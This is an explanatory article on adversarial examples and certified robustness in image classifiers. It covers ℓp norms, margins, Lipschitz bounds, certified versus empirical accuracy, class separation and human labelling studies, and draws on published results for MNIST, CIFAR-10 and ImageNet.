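# Adversarial Examples and the Assumption That Similar Inputs Give Similar Outputs

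## Classifiers, margins and distances between inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a trained model's output wrong. People usually can't see the change. For example, a photograph still shows a dog, but the model now labels it a truck. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2013, mostly in image classification, because they contradict the proximity assumption, which people who build and test learned systems tend to take for granted. This is the assumption that inputs close to each other receive outputs close to each other, and in classification the same label. Ordinary trained networks violate it, and much research now aims to measure how badly they do so and to prove, for particular networks and inputs, that it holds within a stated distance. Both tasks require exact definitions of what a classifier computes and what "close"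 means.

### From pixel values to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In a colour image, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. A step of one is called a grey level and is the smallest change the file can record. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, which is why distances are often written as fractions like 8/255. Multiplying by 255 converts a change in a pixel value back into grey levels, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) does in its plots.

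A classifier is a function from this list of numbers, x, to a list of scores, one for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) distinguish the scores from the label in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees. The scores vary continuously as the input changes, but the label stays constant over a region of inputs and changes abruptly when the input crosses a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the top score.

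A neural network computes the scores in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of provable robustness, defines the standard network this way, with no ReLU after the last layer, so that the scores can be negative. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct class gets the highest score on most of a large set of labelled examples. After training, the weights and constants stay fixed, and only the input varies.

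A network small enough to work by hand shows the parts together. Suppose the input is just two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. The first layer has two units:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 0.8
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) = 0.2

The last layer gives class A the score h₁ and class B the score 3h₂. Class A wins, 0.8 to 0.6.

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, here 0.2. The label cannot change until the margin falls to zero. How quickly it can fall near a given input depends on its gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of slopes, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the margin rises as that value increases and the others stay fixed. (Training also uses gradients, but those measure the effect of changing the weights.) ReLU networks have simple gradients because each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off,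 giving zero, and the whole network is a linear function as long as no unit switches. In the example both units are on and the margin is 5x₁ − 7x₂, so its gradient is (5, −7).

Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.0167 each, a little over four grey levels, reduces the margin by 12 × 0.0167 = 0.2. The two scores meet at 0.75, and any further step in the same direction changes the label to B. If both values rise together, the two slopes nearly cancel and the margin falls at a rate of only 2, so each value must rise by 0.1, about 25 grey levels, before the label changes. The direction of a change can therefore matter more than its size, and the signs in the gradient show which way to move each value to reduce the margin.

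Real networks have thousands of input values instead of two, and the slopes can add up to a very steep one. Brau and colleagues took one small colour photograph and followed the margin of a ResNet-56, a common 56-layer image classifier, in the direction where it initially falls fastest. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average loss of about 146 units of margin per unit of distance. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless one also knows how steep the scores are. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, relate margin to robustness through the length of the gradient, whose largest value over all inputs is the score's Lipschitz constant.

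### How far apart two inputs are

The 0.07 above presupposes a way of measuring distance. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes that turns x into x + δ. A norm condenses that list into one number, its size, and two norms dominate the field:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the input.

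The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, measured in a chosen norm. A classifier is robust at x if it gives the same label everywhere in that ball. With two input values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square, because ℓ∞ lets every value change by the full ε at once. With n input values, the ℓ∞ ball is an n-dimensional cube.

Even the nearest dangerous altered input can differ between the two norms. In the hand-worked network, reaching the closest tie under ℓ∞ changes both values by the same amount, 0.0167. Reaching the closest tie under ℓ2 changes x₁ by −0.0135 and x₂ by +0.0189, a distance of 0.0233, because putting more of the change where the slope is greater shortens the straight-line distance.

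How large the usual radii are depends on the images, and three collections account for most of the results in this field:

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, consists of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 values.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes as a labelled subset of a larger web collection, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.
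- ImageNet, in the competition version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, contains more than a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines in 1,000 categories, and classifiers typically see each one as a 224 × 224 colour crop of 150,528 values.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) gives typical ℓ∞ test radii of 1/10 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which let every pixel value change by about 25 grey levels and 8 levels respectively. Many papers also use 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The radius has a natural ceiling of 0.5 because, as Li and colleagues point out, any image can then become the same uniform half-grey, and no classifier could be both correct and robust.

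ℓ2 radii are harder to read, because the budget is shared among all the values. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give 36/255 and 1 as the two widely used ones, each belonging to a different family of provable methods. Take 36/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. If all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by 36/√3,072 grey levels, which is about 0.65 of one level. No image file could even store that. An attacker who has to stay with whole grey levels could instead change 1,296 of the values by one level each, since 36² = 1,296, or put everything into a single value and move it by 36 levels. The radius of 1 on ImageNet sounds seven times as generous, but the images have 49 times as many values, and the even share comes to 255/√150,528, or about 0.66 of a grey level. Concentrated on one value, though, the same budget takes it all the way from 0 to 255.

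| Images and ball | Grey levels per value, if all change equally | Grey levels, if one value changes alone | Greatest ℓ2 distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 2.80 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2 | 2 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 0.65 | 36 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 0.09 | 36 | 0.14 |
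| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | 0.66 | 255 | 1.00 |

The last column shows why results under different norms cannot be compared directly. The points in an ℓ∞ ball farthest from its centre are the corners, where every value has changed by the full amount. On CIFAR-10, a corner of the 8/255 ball is at an ℓ2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74, more than twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. But the ℓ2 ball contains images with one value changed by 36 levels, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes, so neither ball contains the other and neither test is harder in every respect. Hu and colleagues prove 73.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images safe at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and another group proves 65 per cent safe at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but we cannot use these figures to rank the two networks.

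A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in the other, but at a radius well below the customary one. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d fits exactly inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r, so a guarantee for the ℓ2 ball also covers the ℓ∞ ball. For an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the converted radius is 0.65 of a grey level, about a third of the smaller customary ℓ∞ radius. Conversely, an ℓ∞ guarantee at ε gives an ℓ2 guarantee at the same ε, and 8/255 is far below 36/255.

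### Three ways to score a classifier

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It does not measure how the classifier labels the other points in the ε-ball around each input.

The true robust accuracy, for a given norm and radius, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is also robust. The ball around each input contains too many images to try them all, and computing the exact figure is infeasible for large networks. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

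Researchers can put an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy by attacking it. They run several search procedures that look for a perturbation inside the ball that makes the classifier mislabel the input. The share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right afterwards is called the empirical robust accuracy. A successful attack produces a perturbation that proves the classifier is not robust at that input. When every attack fails, a harmful perturbation that a better search would have found may still exist, so empirical robust accuracy can overestimate the true robust accuracy on those inputs but cannot underestimate it.

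From below, they prove. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the model's label at a given input, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists at the stated radius. Here failure is the uninformative outcome: the input may be fragile, or it may be perfectly robust and the proof technique too crude to establish it. Certified accuracy can only be too low. (For one family of methods the certificates hold with high probability, typically 99.9 per cent, and the lower limit inherits that qualification.) For the same network, test set, norm and radius, then:

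certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy for the same networks. They trained seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with certification in mind, attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove each image safe. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, clean accuracy was 79.21 per cent, empirical robust accuracy 68.39 and certified accuracy 65.08. Out of every 10,000 images, 331 were classified correctly and survived the attacks but were not proved safe, so the true robust accuracy lies between 65.08 and 68.39 per cent. At 8/255 the three accuracies were much lower, at 53.69, 36.69 and 35.84 per cent, but the true robust accuracy is known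 more precisely, to within one point.

The bracket is not always this tight. Melis and colleagues also tested the network that had served as a teacher for the first of these, which was trained to withstand attacks but not to be easy to verify. It did better on both of the measures that do not require proof, with 88.67 per cent clean accuracy and 72.41 per cent empirical robust accuracy at 2/255. They put its certified accuracy at roughly zero, a rough figure based on only ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two networks, though nobody has proved it, and the near-zero figure does not show that it is fragile.

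Except for clean accuracy, each of these accuracies is measured at a particular radius and means little without it. Hu and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy of 85.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 73.2 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 58.8 per cent at 72/255 and 43.3 per cent at 108/255. Even at the largest of these radii, each value changes by less than two grey levels when all the values change equally.

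## The assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs

True robust accuracy is based on one exact version of the proximity assumption, that the network is robust at each test image. People who rely on the assumption often mean something looser and much easier to satisfy. An ordinary trained network can satisfy several of these looser versions and still mislabel a slightly altered copy of every test image.

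### Continuity, bounded steepness and a constant label

The weakest version of this assumption is continuity. A network's scores are continuous at an input x if, for any tolerance, there is a positive distance r such that every input within r of x has scores within that tolerance of the scores at x. The definition only requires r to be positive, so r could be a tenth of the pixel range or a billionth of a grey level.

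A Lipschitz condition supplies the missing rate. Write F(x) for the list of scores. F satisfies the condition with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) treats as the measure of a network's worst-case sensitivity to small input changes. The same definition applies to the margin. In the hand-worked network, the margin's gradient is never longer than √(5² + 7²) ≈ 8.6, so reducing a margin of 0.2 to zero takes an input change with an ℓ2 length of at least 0.2/8.6 ≈ 0.0233. The nearest tie is at this distance.

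Users usually want robustness, which means that the label stays the same throughout the ε-ball. A large margin and a small Lipschitz constant together imply robustness, but a classifier can be robust without having both. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an example with two training points of different classes and a classifier whose output jumps at the plane midway between them. Because of the jump, the output has no Lipschitz constant, yet the label is constant around each training point out to half the distance between them.

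Ordinary networks are continuous. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers satisfies a Lipschitz condition, though its constant is unknown after ordinary training. Attention layers are also continuous, but no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs because the weights they apply depend on the input. Continuity guarantees that any input with a clear winning class has some ball around it in which the label does not change, but that ball may be too small to matter.

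*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", describes the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". The word "discontinuous" needs some care, because the same paper gives a finite bound on the steepness of each of the eight weight layers in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Multiplied together, the eight bounds give an upper limit of about 793,000 for the whole network, which may be far less steep. The paper stresses that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas small ones would rule them out.

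Searching for the steepest change near an input gives a lower bound on the true steepness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 (about 8 grey levels) of each CIFAR-10 test image for the point where the scores had changed most per unit of distance. The largest change they found per unit of distance averaged about 426 for an ordinary network and 13 for one they had trained for robustness. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 93.81 per cent on clean images, but an attack at the same radius reduced this to 0.00. Although the network was continuous, it had no useful bound on steepness.

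### Most nearby inputs, or all of them

"Nearby inputs get the same label" can mean that nearly all of them do or that every one does. With y as the correct label, the average-case version is

Pr[f(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where someone draws δ at random from the ball and ρ is a small tolerated failure rate. The worst-case version allows no exceptions. Researchers call the average-case property probabilistic robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". There are also intermediate notions that give extra weight to the worst perturbations, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats the worst case as the extreme point of that range.

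A network can satisfy one version of the assumption and fail the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, tested an ordinary 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier labelled 94.85 per cent of the unperturbed images correctly. On those images, it kept the right label for 97.64 per cent of random perturbations at radius 0.03, and for nine in ten of the images it kept the right label for at least 99 per cent of the perturbations. Under AutoAttack, however, its accuracy was 0.0 per cent.

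Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's output, and the reason is mostly geometrical. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is a flat surface at distance ε. To cross it, a perturbation has to move the image by ε in one particular direction, and in thousands of dimensions a random perturbation has almost none of its length in any direction chosen beforehand. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that linear classifiers tolerate random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

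Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the probability itself. If the perturbation is a uniformly random point in an ℓ2 ball of radius R ≥ ε, the chance that it crosses the flat boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/R²)^(d/2).

With d = 3,072, this is less than one in 10¹⁹² for noise of up to twice the adversarial distance, and about one in ten million for noise of up to ten times that distance.

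Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found small adversarial perturbations for about 90 per cent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17 per cent of the images at up to twice the adversarial size, 2.57 per cent at five times and 40.57 per cent at ten times. The flat-boundary formula predicts about 0.02 per cent at ten times. Either the boundary bends towards the images, or the attack missed closer adversarial examples and overestimated the distance to the boundary. Even so, 2,000 random trials at twice the adversarial size would have failed to reveal the vulnerability of almost every vulnerable image.

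Which version matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Zhang and colleagues argue that the average case is more relevant for many applications, since users can often accept a small remaining risk. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but not when someone chooses the perturbations, because they can search for the rare ones that cause errors.

### Where the assumption comes from

Some older prediction methods apply the proximity assumption almost directly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. According to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, the idea is about a thousand years old, but its analysis began with two unpublished reports by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart showed that, with enough data, the method's error rate is at most twice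 the lowest achievable.

Kernel methods replace the single neighbour with a weighted sum over the training examples, often with weights that shrink as exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where x is the input, xᵢ is a training example and σ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. If two inputs are much closer together than σ, every training example has nearly the same influence on both, so their scores are nearly equal. People who use these weights assume that similar inputs have similar correct outputs, and the method also makes its own outputs similar.

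Deep networks became popular partly because this kind of smoothness is not enough. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) argues that the number of ups and downs in the function to be learned may grow exponentially with the number of factors that interact to produce it, so a learner that only interpolates between neighbours would need examples near all of them. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) likewise states that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension if one assumes only that the target function is Lipschitz.

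Researchers hoped that deep networks would generalize to inputs far from the training examples, such as an image of the same object from another viewpoint, whose pixel values are very different. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that researchers were also assuming that "local generalization—in the very proximity of the training examples—works as expected". They then found adversarial examples, which showed that it doesn't. Researchers had carried the assumption over from methods that enforce it to deep networks, which do not.

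### From tested inputs to untested ones

A team tests a pedestrian detector on ten thousand video frames and wants to predict how it will perform on next month's frames. If those frames come from the same source as the test frames, ordinary statistics lets the team conclude that the error rate will be about the same. This conclusion doesn't require the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs, but it doesn't tell the team whether the detector will handle any particular frame correctly. The team needs the assumption to argue that the detector will handle a frame correctly because it closely resembles one that the detector handled correctly in the test.

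If each value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 grey levels, it can usually take 17 settings. The assumption therefore covers about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images that a file could store, and the test examined only one of them. Brau and colleagues point out that for safety-critical systems, testing against known cases gives no guarantee about untested perturbations.

*Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu's guidance on assuring learned systems, proposes proving this assumption where possible. Since a proof around a single data point covers only a small region, one first groups the data into clusters whose members all have the same label, then tries to prove that the network gives one label throughout a ball around each cluster's centre. A controller could later check whether a new input falls inside one of these "safe regions". For inputs outside them, the engineer still has to assume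 that similar inputs give similar outputs.

Spelled out, the usual reasoning goes like this:

1. A tiny change to an input does not alter its true class.
2. The model is accurate on inputs from a given source.
3. If the model is right at an input, it is also right at inputs very close to it.
4. Therefore a tiny change to an input from that source does not alter the model's label, except at the few inputs it already gets wrong.

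The claim about true classes is well supported for images, because the labels come from people and small perturbations do not affect what people see, as Prach and Lampert (2024) observe in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. Test sets support the claim about accuracy. The assumption that a model that is correct at one point is also correct at nearby points has no such support of its own, and people tend to accept it because the model did well on the test.

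High test accuracy does not imply that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Test accuracy is an average over inputs from a particular source, such as a camera, and a camera will almost never produce a photograph with one specific pattern of tiny changes added. A model could mislabel every photograph altered this way and still make no errors on the test.

Prach and Lampert construct a case in which this happens. Each input has many large features, each randomly +1 or −1, and one tiny feature, say +0.01 or −0.01. The true class is a fixed but arbitrary function of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always agrees with it. A classifier that uses only the tiny feature is right on every input from the source. Changing that feature by 0.011 can flip its sign, which makes the classifier wrong on every input, but the large features, which determine the true class, are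 unchanged. The conclusion is therefore false for every input, even though the claims about true classes and accuracy both hold perfectly.

Szegedy and colleagues saw the same puzzle in their results and suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable yet "dense", lying close to every test case as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. The improbability fits, but adversarial inputs cannot literally be dense if the network's scores are continuous. Each image whose correct class scores strictly highest has a ball around it that contains no adversarial inputs, so they can be near every image but not arbitrarily near.

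### Inputs and tasks for which it is false

No useful classifier satisfies the assumption at a class boundary. Suppose a photograph of a cat fades into one of a dog in small steps. If the classifier labels the two photographs differently, then two consecutive steps must have different labels, however small the steps are. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label avoids this. People could not say which label is right in the middle of the fade either, so a change of label there is not a defect. The assumption therefore has to be about inputs that occur in practice, and we have to hope that few of them lie within ε of a true boundary.

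For some tasks, the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs is false at every input. The parity of a string of bits is odd or even according to how many ones it contains, so flipping any bit changes it. A nearest-neighbour classifier that had memorized every string except the one it was classifying would always be wrong, because all the closest strings have the opposite parity. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. Its designers wanted this because a fingerprint that changed only slightly after a small edit would help a forger.

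Parity violates the assumption only for perturbations large enough to flip a bit. If the bits are encoded as +1 and −1, a program can round off any noise before computing the parity, so changing each value by less than 1 doesn't alter the answer. Whether the assumption holds for a task therefore depends on whether the distance between differently labelled inputs is large compared with ε, and one can measure that distance for a given set of images.

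### How far apart differently labelled images are

Yang and colleagues call a set of classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. When r is at least ε, the ε-balls around images with different labels do not overlap, though they may touch. The researchers measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest training image with a different label in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. They repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

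| Images | Usual ε | Smallest distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance found | Smallest distance with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every distance exceeds 2ε, and the distances from test images to training images are slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 grey levels in at least one value. Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of exceptions from these figures, including duplicates that no classifier can get entirely right because the copies have different labels: an SVHN image labelled once as a one and once as a five, and some ImageNet photographs labelled both cat and dog.

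They then prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. The classifier gives each class a score equal to the distance from x to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At a genuine input, the score of its own class is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After a move of less than r, the score of its own class is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the label does not change. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict on separated data, even if current training methods produce a trade-off between them.

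The proof needs the distance to every possible member of a class, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that any closer pairs are too rare to show up in the test sets. Sutton and colleagues analyse a model in which sampled distances are very misleading. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap and the true separation is zero. Yet in 3,072 dimensions, two randomly drawn points from opposite classes are almost always about 1.4 apart, so sampled distances would suggest that the classes are far apart.

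The random labels also weaken the argument. Yang and colleagues included them to show that real classes are further apart than arbitrary groupings, and the smallest distances do fall with random labels. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they stay above 2ε, so the proof would guarantee that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for those training images even if their labels were meaningless. The average distance on CIFAR-10 falls only from 0.479 to 0.476. Much of the measured separation seems to come from images being far apart in general, which is little evidence of whether a network can learn to keep the classes apart.

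To show that networks can at least represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 100.00 per cent accuracy, and 99.99 per cent under attack. They call the access an unfair advantage, and the finding shows only what a standard network can fit when it is trained with the test data.

Learning a robust classifier from labelled examples alone can be far harder. In Prach and Lampert's construction, rounding the large features to +1 or −1 and applying the true function to them also gives a robust classifier. But that function is arbitrary, so seeing its value for some combinations of features doesn't help predict its value for others. With 23 features, the large ones have over four million combinations, and a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2 per cent of them. Every learning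 method's robust accuracy, averaged over all the possible functions, then stays below 51 per cent, barely better than guessing.

In the other direction, Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of r on inputs with d values between 0 and 1, then 37 × ⌈1/r⌉ᵈ training examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99 per cent robust accuracy at half that radius (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). With r = 0.106, from the CIFAR-10 measurements, and d = 3072, this comes to 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Photographs have much more structure than arbitrary points in a cube, so a method that exploits the structure may need far fewer, but a method that relies only on proximity will not reach that accuracy with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

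## Which inputs count as similar

The proximity assumption means nothing until we choose how to measure the distance between inputs, and some choices make it trivially true. If every pair of different images is at distance 1, a ball of radius 0.5 around an image contains only that image, so every classifier satisfies the assumption. If the distance between two images is the difference between the scores the network gives them, nearby images get similar scores by definition, however badly the network behaves. The assumption is a real claim about a model only if the distance is defined independently of that model, and it is worth testing only if the distance reflects what matters for the task.

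### Pixel norms as a way of copying labels

Most research on images measures the difference δ between two images with an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The ℓ2 norm is the case p = 2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Researchers also use ℓ0, the number of values that change, although it isn't strictly a norm. A computer can calculate each of these in one pass over the image, and the set of images within a given distance has a simple shape, which makes both attacks and proofs easier.

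Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives another reason. Testing a classifier on an arbitrary image requires the correct label, and asking a person for each one is slow and expensive. If every image in a small ball around a labelled photograph has the same true class, the researcher can copy the photograph's label to all of them. The ball should therefore be as large as possible without crossing into another class. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep perturbations invisible.

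Perturbations at the usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels, are often visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether bird photographs had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs, each in an unaltered version and in four versions attacked with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. They had seen examples first, so they knew what to look for. They did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but they spotted most of the perturbed images at 4 levels and over 80 per cent at 8. Someone who notices a strange texture on a bird can still name the species, so a researcher can give the perturbed image the same label as the original even when the perturbation is visible.

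### Where pixel distance and human judgement part

Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. In ℓ2, the closest two images from different classes are a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8, yet it is still clearly a 4. An ℓ2 radius large enough to allow this noise therefore also allows a 4 to be changed into a 9. The ℓ∞ distances are in the right order, at 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair from different classes. An ℓ∞ limit restricts how much each pixel can change, so an attacker cannot completely erase a stroke or draw a new one.

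Both norms can assign a large distance to a small shift. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels go from white to black and 20 from black to white. The ℓ2 distance is √40 ≈ 6.3 and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the maximum possible, yet people would still read the same digit. By contrast, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change, an ℓ2 distance of at most √20 ≈ 4.5.

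Classifiers can fail when an image is rotated or shifted. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 99 to 26 per cent on MNIST, from 93 to 3 on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 on ImageNet. A 30-degree rotation is not slight, but people still recognise the object. Engstrom and colleagues also found that robustness to pixel changes does not imply robustness to rotations and shifts.

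In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) object to the usual practice of measuring similarity with ℓp norms, because two images can look alike without being close in such a norm. Images that are close can also look different. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19, while a random perturbation of the same length is imperceptible. They also cite Sharif and colleagues for the finding that ℓ∞ perturbations of 25 grey levels, about three times the usual radius of 8, can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10.

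### When the label should have changed

If a ball around an image contains images of another class, a classifier that gives the whole ball the first image's label misclassifies them. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this error an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the true class changes but the model's output does not.

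Researchers first looked for different-looking images that a network scores the same, without limiting the distance between them. An ordinary network discards information and can't be run backwards, so they built one that keeps all of it. It turns an ImageNet image into an equally long list of numbers. Of these, 1,000 are class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. It looked like the second image but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5 per cent, about the same as a standard 18-layer network's. A search using gradients gave similar results on a standard 152-layer network, though the scores matched only approximately.

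Jacobsen and colleagues argue that networks can ignore features people rely on because of the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives the correct label a higher probability. Once a few features are enough to make that probability high, training doesn't push the network to use the others.

These images were far from the originals in pixel distance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that the same failure also occurs inside ℓp balls, and that it affects classifiers trained for robustness more than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues then tested this with people.

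The researchers took 100 MNIST test images. For each one, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find the closest match, then altered the test image to resemble that match as closely as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the image agreed on a label different from the original.

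| Images | Share with a new label, according to people |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated (about 25 pixels changed) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 0.3 rows matter most, because many papers use that radius on MNIST. Balls of this radius around differently labelled MNIST training images cannot overlap, according to Yang and colleagues' measurements. Yet about a fifth of the balls that Tramèr and colleagues searched contain an image that people assign to another class. The two results are compatible because those other-class images aren't in MNIST. Distances between collected images are therefore a poor guide to how far those images are from the true class boundary.

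Tramèr and colleagues also ran a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at radius 0.4 on the 100 images altered automatically for that radius. It gave 96 per cent of them their original label, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 per cent. The proof correctly establishes that the label stays constant, but for many of these images the label should change.

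The general argument goes as follows. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x into another true class.

- If a classifier is robust at x with a radius larger than ε*(x), it must mislabel at least one image in the ball.
- If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the guarantee doesn't cover harmless changes larger than the radius, such as a one-pixel shift.

When a distance ranks some harmless changes as larger than some harmful ones, any radius will either include some harmful changes or exclude some harmless ones. A smaller radius can exclude the harmful changes, but then the assumption no longer covers many of the harmless changes people wanted it to cover.

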